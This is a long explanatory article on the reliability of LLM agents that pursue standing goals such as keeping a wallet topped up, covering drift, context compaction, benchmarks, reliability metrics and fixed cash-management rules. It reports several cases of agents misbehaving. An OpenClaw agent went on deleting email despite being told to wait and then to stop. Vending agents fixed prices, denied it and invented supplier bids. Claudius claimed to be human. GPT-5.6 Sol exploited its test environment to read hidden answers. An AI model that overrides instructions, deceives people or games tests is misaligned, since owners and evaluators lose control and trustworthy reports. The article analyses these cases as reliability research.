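With one quantity to control, both models largely succeeded. With two independent quantities, they often held both near their targets for a while and then began adding to one of them without limit. These are steps from one of GPT-4o mini's worst trials:

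| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 287 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | 7 | 354 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 10,978 |

The model kept A within 10 of its target in every step that the paper prints, so it hadn't simply become incoherent. In another trial, it correctly let B fall from 48 above the target to 31 above. Then it started adding 5 at a time, and B finished 131 above.

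Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. One is that models fall back on maximising when they are confused, because the reinforcement learning used to train them usually rewards more of a good thing. Another is self-imitation, in which the model continues the pattern of its own recent actions regardless of the instructions. The table fits self-imitation rather well, because the additions rise by 5 each time, whereas a model maximising B could have added a huge number immediately. But the experiments didn't separate the two explanations.

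A third hypothesis, from Pihlakas and Kuriakose, is that training adds up objectives without diminishing returns. Suppose an agent can distribute 10 units between two needs. If each need's value is the number of units it receives, 10 + 0 is worth as much as 5 + 5, and the agent loses nothing by neglecting one need. If the value is instead the square root of that number, an even split is worth √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 and a completely lopsided one √10 ≈ 3.16. In their own task of this kind, returns did diminish and the model could see its rewards, yet in one trial Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted from a split of 3 and 7 to one of 10 and 0 within 11 steps. It ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the two improved results markedly, though some trials still failed.

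The paper gives examples of failures instead of failure rates, and it covers only two small models from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would do this. In a post about the same work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that models usually didn't recover once they had begun to run away.

The basic wallet task has one balance to control, so it resembles the case that the models handled. If the owner adds a second balance, such as a stock of the separate token used to pay network fees, the task becomes more like the hard case. Stating an upper limit in the instruction would help, as would having ordinary code calculate the amount to send. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang and colleagues give the standard control rule u = K(r − y), where r is the target, y the current reading and K the strength of the correction.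 With a target of 132 and K = 1, the rule sends 50 when the wallet holds 82 and nothing when it holds 132. At 182 it gives −50, which means returning the surplus. Because the correction changes sign at the target, the rule doesn't favour an ever larger balance.

### Drift before the context is full

A common explanation for this drift is that the context window fills up, the original instruction disappears or gets buried, and the agent strays from its goal. If so, a larger context window should prevent most drift.

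BioBlue is hard to reconcile with this account, because a history of 100 short steps was enough to produce the failures, and the context window was still far from full. The longer test by Arike and colleagues also stayed within the models' context limits. They tried to separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token, drift was much lower in almost every case. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the model's own replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these random replies.

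This suggests that models copy earlier behaviour in their context, and that distance from the instruction matters less. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin, since most of the correlations behind the copying explanation were not statistically significant. A repeated token may also be unusually easy to ignore, so the first result doesn't rule out that a long history of real emails would make a model lose track of the goal. Menon and colleagues provide more direct evidence of copying. At the same point in the simulation, models that had kept to the goal throughout their own history departed from it when they were given GPT-4o mini's history instead.

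*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tests agents on much longer runs, which can exceed 20 million tokens. The agent operates a simulated vending machine. In the abstract, which Pihlakas and colleagues quote, Backlund and Petersson report no clear correlation between breakdowns and when the context filled, and suggest that memory limits aren't the cause. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. No model of that time could hold 20 million tokens at once, so most of each run took place after the context had filled. An agent could forget an order on day 20 and run into trouble because of it on day 60, even if the context first filled on neither day.

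Keeping an agent's full history in context can still make its behaviour worse. In the loop experiments by Chen and colleagues, models repeated calls pointlessly even with their whole history available, and they did so more often after compaction. A larger context window would delay the extra loops caused by compaction, but the other loops would remain. It would also keep more of the agent's own bad examples in context, where the agent can copy them.

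### An instruction lost in compaction

The best-known case in which a full context does seem to be responsible occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". It then started deleting her email.

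Yue's screenshots show the agent running one command after another, with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

Yue's posts are first-hand and her explanation is plausible, but they don't include the summary that replaced the old context, so readers can't confirm that the instruction was missing from it. A later reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* suggests another explanation. In it, Yue says she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and may have missed one. Both explanations could be true, since a leftover instruction to be proactive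 would have mattered more once the instruction to wait was gone. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* presents the event as Yue's report, not an independent finding.

Neither explanation accounts for the last three messages, which she sent while the deletions were under way. The runtime, which is ordinary code, may have held them back until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and continued deleting. The screenshots don't show whether the fault was in the runtime or the model.

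Prohibitions are probably easier to lose than other instructions. Each wallet top-up adds a call, a result and a new balance to the history, but the rule "use only the reserve" adds nothing as long as the agent obeys it. A summary of what has happened so far could therefore cover every transfer and still omit the rule. The risk also grows with each compaction. If each one has a 98% chance of keeping the rule and nothing restores it once it is lost, the chance that it survives 30 compactions is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

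The runtime can avoid this by storing the owner's exact words in a file and including them in every request, outside the part it compacts. Yue's approval rule was in a chat message, while OpenClaw's standing instructions were in files, and she had to edit those by hand to remove them. Wang and colleagues recommend restating the original task periodically, keeping an explicit list of current goals, and monitoring for signs that the agent is drifting from them. Their argument is theoretical, though the stronger prompts in the trading experiment give some support for stating the goal emphatically. Restating the goal wasn't enough when the models also had to abandon an established habit.

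Restarts can cause the same loss. If the runtime crashes and resumes without the saved conversation, the agent loses any conditions the owner added in chat and the identifiers of any pending transfers.

### Records that go out of date

Old figures accumulate in a long context. After a week, the wallet agent's history may contain balances of 82, 132, 92 and 142, each correct when the agent read it. The agent can easily choose the wrong one, and compaction can make this mistake more likely by dropping the time of each reading.

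The agent's own errors can also enter the record. Suppose it treats an accepted transfer as completed and writes "topped up, no action needed" in its notes, but the transfer fails ten minutes later. On the next run, the agent reads the note before checking the balance, or instead of checking it. The robot memory built by Shaji and colleagues, which recorded failed tasks as successes, had this weakness. Some runs in the original *Vending-Bench* also collapsed after the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order it had placed.

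The simplest cure is to start each check afresh, as the Sigil agent does. This also removes the agent's earlier actions, so there is no pattern to continue, but the agent forgets any transfer it has just sent. A better arrangement is to throw away the conversation but keep a short record in a database, and to build each new context from three parts:

```
context = owner's instructions, word for word, from a file
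        + unfinished transfers, with identifiers and keys, from the database
        + both balances, read just now, with the time of each reading
```

The runtime should write the database entries from the payment system's replies. If the model writes them, a mistake in one run looks like a fact in the next.

An agent that is given only the current state can't detect that the wallet's balance dips every Friday, or that it has already topped up the wallet four times today. Ordinary code can calculate such figures and add a line like "4 transfers totalling 200 in the last 24 hours" to the model's input. That line would also help the model detect that it has been topping up a wallet that was already full.

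### Simulated and real shops

Running a shop brings these problems together, because the agent must remember orders, track stock and cash, and deal with people who want something else. In the current version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, starting with $500. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs. These were the leading results in September 2026:

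| Model | Mean final balance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

The gap between the two Claude models is far smaller than either margin. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. On average, all five models still ended the year with much more money than they started with. In the first version of the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, including "meltdown" loops from which agents rarely recovered.

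A high average doesn't prove that the agent kept to its instructions all year. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer business simulation, makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. The task also rewards accumulation without limit, so it can't show whether the same model would stop at a floor of 100.

The problems reported with recent models have more to do with judgement and honesty than with losing track of the task. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have closed. In a version with competing agents, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its rivals and steered them to expensive suppliers, then denied this months later in simulated time. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven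 AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids during the test.

The agents were told to make money and persistently pursued that goal by means that a decent owner would forbid, so "goal drift" is the wrong name for this behaviour. Good conduct may even lower the score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier models and also performed worse. Both changes came in the same model, so the post doesn't establish that one caused the other.

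Trials with real money have gone worse, mostly with older models. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could work for days or weeks without human help. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of the system prompt, which gave the agent the open-ended goal of generating profits, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and asked it not to order far more than about 30 of each product.

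Claudius lost money at first. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that it let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The discounts look like the first of the four faults, since pleasing the customer seems to have displaced profit as the goal. They also resemble the results of the trading experiment, in which appeals to helpfulness swayed the models more than demands did. But Claudius may have been a poor negotiator from its first day, in which case its behaviour didn't drift.

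In December 2025, journalists at the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in their newsroom, with a second agent acting as chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, Futurism reports. It went bankrupt after the journalists manipulated the agent into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The supervising agent didn't prevent this, perhaps because a model in that role can be persuaded in the same way.

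Andon Labs has since given an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. According to the headline on Slashdot's summary of a visit in September 2026, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. A human manager might have lost money there too, so to connect the losses with drift, Andon Labs would have to compare Luna's early and recent decisions with the same written instructions and check what was in its context for each decision.

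## Measuring the reliability of a loop

Average success, the number of successful runs divided by the total number of runs, doesn't fully show how far an owner can rely on an agent. Suppose two agents each succeed in 75% of their runs. One always completes the same three-quarters of its tasks and fails the rest, so its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. The other has a 75% chance of success on every task, so its owner can't predict which runs will fail.

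Two other measures use repeated attempts at a task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. pass@k suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that works. It doesn't suit an agent that transfers money from a wallet, because every attempt may move money. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure how consistently agents serve customers. Even leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 in the retail domain was below 25%.

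If c of n recorded runs succeeded, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, reports both measures.

Suppose the wallet agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four of those runs, and in 15 of them all four succeeded. pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or 21%. Only two runs failed, so every group of four contains a success, and pass@4 is 100%.

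Eight runs are too few to estimate either figure reliably. An agent with a true success rate of 75% would still fail four times in a row about 0.4% of the time. One more success would have raised the estimate of pass^4 from 21% to 50%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 7%. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average when the success rate is itself estimated from a few runs.

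On a benchmark, researchers calculate these figures for each task and then average them over the tasks. With enough runs, the two agents from the start of this section would get:

| Agent | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the same 75% of tasks every time | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Has a 75% chance on every task | 75% | 99.6% | 31.6% |

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by average success to get a single measure of consistency. On this measure, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.42. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) estimates how much a whole benchmark score varies between identical runs.

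### A month of ten-minute checks

A standing goal requires a much larger k than four or eight. If the wallet agent checks the balance every ten minutes, it makes 6 × 24 × 30 = 4,320 checks in 30 days. Suppose each check takes one cycle and has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a wrong transfer. The chance of a month without a wrong transfer is then 0.999⁴³²⁰, or 1.3%, and the agent would make about four on average. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per cycle would have to fall to about 1 in 430,000.

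The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on three assumptions that aren't safe for a wallet: that errors are independent, that the 0.1% applies to every cycle, and that one error makes the whole month a failure.

Errors often come in clusters, which, at a given average rate, makes a month without errors more likely but a bad month worse. In Lee's analysis of Toolathlon runs, one off-path call made another more likely, and an agent that misreads the unit of a balance will probably misread it again ten minutes later. Suppose wrong transfers come in bursts of ten while the average rate stays at 0.1%. A burst starts in 0.01% of cycles, and the chance of at least one wrong transfer in the month drops to 35%. In the extreme case, one wallet in a thousand has a faulty setup that makes every cycle go wrong. The average rate is still 0.1%, but 999 owners never see an error and the other loses money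 at every check until the reserve is empty.

The error rate also depends on what the agent has to do. In most cycles the balance is above 100 and the right action is to do nothing. If only 30 cycles a month call for a transfer, and the 0.1% error rate was measured on such cycles, the chance of a wrong transfer among them is 3%. If 0.1% is instead the average over all 4,320 cycles, moving all the errors into those 30 raises the monthly chance of at least one error only from 98.7% to 99.1%. An error rate is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which cycles it covers.

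### Errors that the next cycle can repair

The assumption that one error makes the whole month a failure is the weakest of the three. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of overlooking a low balance at each check. Under the restore goal, it has an hour to bring the balance back to 100, which gives it about six checks. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it overlooks the low balance at all six is 0.05⁶, or less than two in a hundred million. Pass@6 is the right measure for this kind of error because a single success is enough.

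Clustering of failures now hurts the owner, because an agent that mistakes base units for USDC will wrongly conclude at all six checks that the goal is met, and the extra attempts achieve nothing. Under the never-below goal, a later attempt cannot repair a failure.

Other errors vary in how much it costs to undo them:

| Error | Possible repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missed top-up | Send the money at the next check | Time spent below the floor |
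| Double top-up | Return 50 to the reserve | 2 USDC in fees |
| Bill paid twice | Ask the supplier for a refund | Up to the full bill |
| Money sent to a stranger's address | Usually none | The full amount |

The `transfer` schema in the running example permits only the owner's two wallets, so the last error can't happen there, but it could if the tool accepted any address. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong transfers are double top-ups and one goes to a stranger. With the original 0.1% error rate and independent errors, the chance of losing money to a stranger during the month is 4.2%. This is far below the 98.7% chance of at least one wrong transfer, but still too high for most owners.

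A repair also needs a trigger. A missed top-up leaves the balance below 100, which can trigger another top-up at the next check. A double top-up leaves 182 in the wallet, which is above the floor, so the surplus may stay there until someone notices.

The risk of error compounds over thousands of cycles, so irreversible transfers are a concern. But an agent that often misses a top-up can still restore the balance in time, so compounding gives little reason to expect that the wallet will usually be short of money.

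### Twelve metrics from Princeton

Average success and pass^k don't measure how well an agent handles a rephrased instruction or how much damage it does when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics. The Princeton team released it as a preprint in February 2026 and published a final version at ICML later that year.

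| Dimension | What the metrics compare or count | Question for the wallet's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and resources used across repeated runs | Does the same low balance lead to the same result every time? |
| Robustness | Accuracy under tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Does the agent still work if "keep at least 100" becomes "don't go under 100"? |
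| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | When the agent is 90% sure, is it right 90% of the time? |
| Safety | Tasks without a rule violation, and the severity of violations | How often does the agent break a rule, and how badly? |

For outcome consistency, they ran each task five times, calculated the share of successes p, and averaged (2p − 1)² over the tasks. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. According to the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint's formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected formula is smoother, but with so few runs it still somewhat overstates consistency. A task that the agent passes half the time by pure chance scores 0.2 on average instead of zero.

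Each robustness metric is the accuracy under altered conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success rates. Discrimination is measured by AUROC, the probability that the agent was more confident in a success than in a failure. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. In this paper, it is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is 90% sure of success but fails scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 on that task.

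Safety is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity, where severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that commits the most serious violation in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99 for safety. If each of 30 top-ups a month carried the same 1% risk, the owner would have a 26% chance of at least one such violation that month.

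### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't include GPT-6 Astra. Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on 165 GAIA tasks, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them.

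The researchers ran each task five times. They also tested five rewordings of each task and did runs in which tools failed with a probability of 20%. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, but this didn't make the agents fully repeatable. Runs still differed because small variations in how a server schedules its calculations can change which token is most likely.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose considerably. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. According to Princeton's dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and the reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87.

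Those two ranges exaggerate the contrast because their scales differ. Accuracy can fall to zero, but an agent that fails every task still gets a high reliability score for consistency. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15, at 0.80. An agent that always reported 50% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.75 regardless of its results. The nine lowest-ranked agents all scored below that, so by this measure their reported confidence was worse than a constant 50%.

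The separate dimensions are more informative than the total. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked agents. Consistency shows much less of a trend, with the agent that has 80.0% accuracy scoring 0.77 and one with 27.6% scoring 0.76. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Agents also tended to choose the same types of action in every run but in a different order. Whether the agent reads the reserve or the operating balance first would matter to someone auditing the wallet, but not to the owner.

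Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed in explicit ways, such as timeouts and error responses. Kraishan's experiment showed that agents notice explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values, so a high score here doesn't mean that an agent would question a false balance of 120. Rewording the instruction reduced accuracy more, and agents kept between 76% and 96% of it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also extends τ-bench's consistency test with altered conditions and injected faults.

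Violations were less frequent in recent models. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. However, an LLM judged the violations, and each benchmark used only one agent program, so another program might produce a different pattern of violations.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy. A model that never fails would also be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from that point, and two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the two agents with 75% success above. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Nobody reviews the wallet agent's 3 a.m. transfer before it takes effect, as a person would review an assistant's output.

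### A stricter bar means shorter tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and an 80% horizon for success four times out of five. Both come from a curve fitted to the model's results on more than a hundred software tasks.

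In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on tasks of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 1 hour 3 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the tasks by a factor of almost 14. Extending the same kind of curve gives about 14 minutes at 90% and 9 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is an extrapolation that a few odd failures on very short tasks could change a great deal. But a wallet's owner needs a success rate well above 99%, and the 14-hour figure provides almost no information about reliability at that level.

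If the risk of failure compounded at a constant rate per minute of work, the model's 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, or 4 hours 40 minutes. The estimated 80% horizon is much shorter, at 1 hour 3 minutes. The model fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones, so a constant error rate per minute doesn't describe it well.

METR later estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval is wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit.

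Cheating makes success harder to define. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had run in the same ReAct-based agent program. In one task it extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. The Princeton team found a similar problem in GAIA, where agents could read the answers in a stored file or look them up on websites that had copied the benchmark. The team has since blocked both methods. A reliability figure that counts such runs as successes would not show how reliably an agent completes tasks whose answers aren't stored anywhere.

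METR's benchmark ranks models and shows large gains over time, so Witkin goes too far in *Against the METR graph* when he argues that it reveals almost nothing of substance about what AI will be able to do. But some of the limitations he quotes from METR's own paper matter a great deal for an agent managing a wallet. The tasks don't involve other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. A programmer can usually fix a faulty line and run the test again, but an agent with a reserve of 500 may not get a second chance.

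Success rates are lower on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. Monitoring is the closer of the two to the wallet's task, and a 79% success rate would be far too low for an unattended payment agent.

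In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the task length at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This comparison weakens the case for applying benchmark horizons to ordinary work, but it can't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because it mixes different tasks and scoring methods.

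METR's later update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The floor is easy to verify, but whether the agent was right to let a bill wait is closer to these tasks, which need judgement to assess.

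### What one-off tasks leave out

A benchmark usually gives each attempt a fresh copy of the environment. If an agent sends 50 twice in one attempt, the next attempt still starts with 82 in the wallet and 500 in the reserve. With a real wallet, the next check starts with 182 and 398, plus whatever the agent has written in its notes. The k attempts in pass^k are independent by design, while the cycles of a standing goal share balances, records and habits.

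One-off tasks also tend to start when there is something to do, but 4,290 of the wallet's 4,320 monthly checks might require no transfer. A test with only low balances would miss an agent that occasionally sends money when the wallet is full.

Estimating the rate of rare errors takes more data than any of these benchmarks provides. At the usual 95% confidence level, five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Even a month of 4,320 clean cycles is compatible with a rate of 0.07% per cycle, and at that rate the next month would have a 95% chance of at least one error. To show that the rate is below one in 430,000, the owner would need about 1.3 million clean cycles, or 25 years of ten-minute checks. The agent wouldn't stay the same for that long, because models, prices and payment software change. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests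 at regular intervals for this reason.

The owner also needs to measure success for each breach. Suppose the wallet spends a total of four hours below the floor in 30 days, which puts it above the floor 99.4% of the time. The agent failed its goal of restoring the balance within an hour if this was a single four-hour breach, but met the goal every time if it was 24 breaches of ten minutes each. To distinguish these cases, the runtime has to record the length of each breach. It should also count reversible and irreversible wrong transfers separately.

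A simulator can run a month of bills, lost replies and delayed transfers in much less time while keeping their schedule realistic. *Vending-Bench 2* similarly simulates a year of running a business. For the wallet, each simulated month could count as one attempt, which succeeds if the agent fixes every breach within an hour and makes no irreversible error. If 19 of 20 months succeed, the average success rate is 95%, but the estimated chance of twelve successful months in a row (pass^12) is C(19, 12) / C(20, 12), or 40%.

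## Fixed rules and spending limits around the model

Ordinary code can keep 100 USDC in a wallet without calling a language model. The usual way to write it is a trigger-and-target rule, which refills the wallet to a target whenever the balance falls to a trigger:

```
every 10 minutes:
    position = balance + transfers on the way
    if position <= trigger:
        transfer(reserve, operating, target - position)
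```

With a trigger of 100 and a target of 132, the rule sends 50 when the wallet holds 82. If that transfer is still pending ten minutes later, the rule already counts the position as 132, so it doesn't send another.

### Choosing the target

A low target means frequent top-ups, each with a fee. A high target leaves money idle in the operating wallet when it could earn interest in the reserve. In 1966 the economists Miller and Orr worked out the cheapest compromise for companies that hold cash alongside investments:

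target = floor + (3 × F × σ² / (4 × i))^(1/3)

F is the fee per transfer, σ² is the variance of the daily change in the balance, and i is the daily interest rate. With a floor of 100, a fee of 1, a variance of 400 (a typical daily swing of 20) and a daily rate of 0.0002 (about 7.3% a year), the fraction is 1,200 / 0.0008 = 1,500,000. Its cube root is about 114, and adding the floor gives a target of about 214.

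The full model also has an upper limit, so it can return a surplus, which a rule with only a trigger and a target never does. Breaking Down Finance's *Miller-Orr model* sets this limit at the floor plus three times the cube root, which gives 443 here. When the balance reaches the limit, the rule moves the surplus back to the reserve, leaving 214 in the wallet. It does nothing while the balance is between the two limits.

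The formula comes from adding up two costs. Let z be the distance from the floor to the target and h the distance from the floor to the upper limit. If the balance wanders at random, it takes z(h − z)/σ² days on average to get from the target to either limit, and it averages (z + h)/3 above the floor. The daily cost is therefore

F × σ² / (z(h − z)) + i × (z + h)/3

The first term is fees and the second is lost interest. The sum is lowest when h = 3z and z³ = 3Fσ²/(4i). For the wallet, this means one transfer about every 66 days, costing about 0.015 a day in fees and 0.031 a day in lost interest. A target of 132 with an upper limit of 196 would mean a transfer about every five days and cost 0.20 a day, more than four times as much.

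The difference is still under 5 USDC a month. A model that checked the wallet every ten minutes at a tenth of a cent per call would use up most of it.

Errors in the estimates don't matter much either, because of the cube root. If the true variance is 800 instead of 400, the best target rises only from 214 to 244.

### What the formula assumes

In Miller and Orr's basic model, the balance follows a random walk. It is equally likely to rise or fall each day, and one day's change doesn't affect the next. Miller and Orr also assume that every transfer has the same fee whatever its size, that transfers arrive immediately, and that the reserve never runs out.

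The wallet may violate all of these assumptions except the fixed fee. If it pays bills and receives nothing from outside, its balance drifts downward and never reaches the upper limit. Miller and Orr included an extension for drift. In the extreme case, where exactly 10 leaves the wallet every day, a top-up of Q costs 10/Q a day in fees and 0.0002 × Q/2 in lost interest. The total is lowest when Q is about 316, which puts the target at 416. One top-up of that size would take more than half of the reserve of 500. Even at a target of 214, the reserve covers only four top-ups from the floor.

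An owner who invests the reserve to earn the return i in the formula risks not having the money available when the wallet needs it. *AgentBank* (2026), a proposal for a shared bank for software agents, estimates that pooling would save 52% to 77% of the idle money that agents hold in separate wallets. The bank would still have to trade returns against the ability to pay, and the paper examines that trade-off using a liquidity freeze in April 2026.

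### Why the trigger has to be above the floor

The never-below goal requires a top-up to start before the balance reaches 100, because payments may leave while the money is on its way.

If the random-walk assumption holds, the owner can calculate how much earlier the top-up must start. For a delay of d days, the chance that the balance falls at least m below the trigger before the top-up arrives is 2 × (1 − Φ(m / (20√d))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep that chance to 1%, m must be about 52√d. The trigger should then be about 111 for a delay of one hour and about 152 for a delay of one day. The delay includes the wait for the next check, so a transfer that takes one minute can leave the wallet exposed for eleven minutes.

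This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes the balance moves in small steps, as in a random walk. A real bill of 40 can take the wallet from 112 to 72 before a trigger of 111 has any effect. If 40 is the most that can leave before a top-up arrives, the trigger should be at least 140. In aCOWtancy's *ACCA FM Syllabus C. Working Capital Management*, a study guide for accountants, management sets the lower limit and can include a safety margin. The owner can therefore replace the floor in the formula with 140, which raises the target to about 254.

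### The argument for leaving the routine to code

Routine top-ups depend on a few numbers, and the owner can say in advance what should happen for each combination. Fixed code always responds to the same numbers in the same way, and the owner can test it on thousands of simulated months before giving it any money. A model given the same numbers has no information to add, and it may misread a unit or repeat a transfer. It therefore makes sense for code to do the top-ups and call the model only for exceptions, such as an empty reserve, an unfamiliar charge or a new instruction in plain English. Automaton already works this way at startup, when its runtime buys credits without involving the model.

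This gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, but the exceptions are also the hardest cases. If the model handles five a month and gets each one wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in a month is still 23%.

A programmer can't foresee everything, and the rule above has a gap as a result. If a transfer disappears and nothing marks it as failed, the rule keeps counting it as on the way and never sends another. A model might detect that the transfer has been pending for two days when transfers normally take a minute.

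Researchers have tested this trade-off on shop stock, which resembles a cash balance. The stock falls as customers buy, the shop orders more, and deliveries take time. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, compared language models with a fixed rule on 1,320 cases, each lasting about a year of weekly orders. The rule estimates demand from past sales, sets a target, subtracts the stock already on its way and limits the size of each order. The score is profit as a share of the revenue from meeting all demand with nothing left over, and a loss counts as zero. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

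| Conditions | Rule alone | Model alone | Model can change the rule's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.538 |
| Steady random demand | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 |
| Demand with an upward trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 |
| Four-week delivery, synthetic demand | 0.536 | 0.434 | 0.540 |
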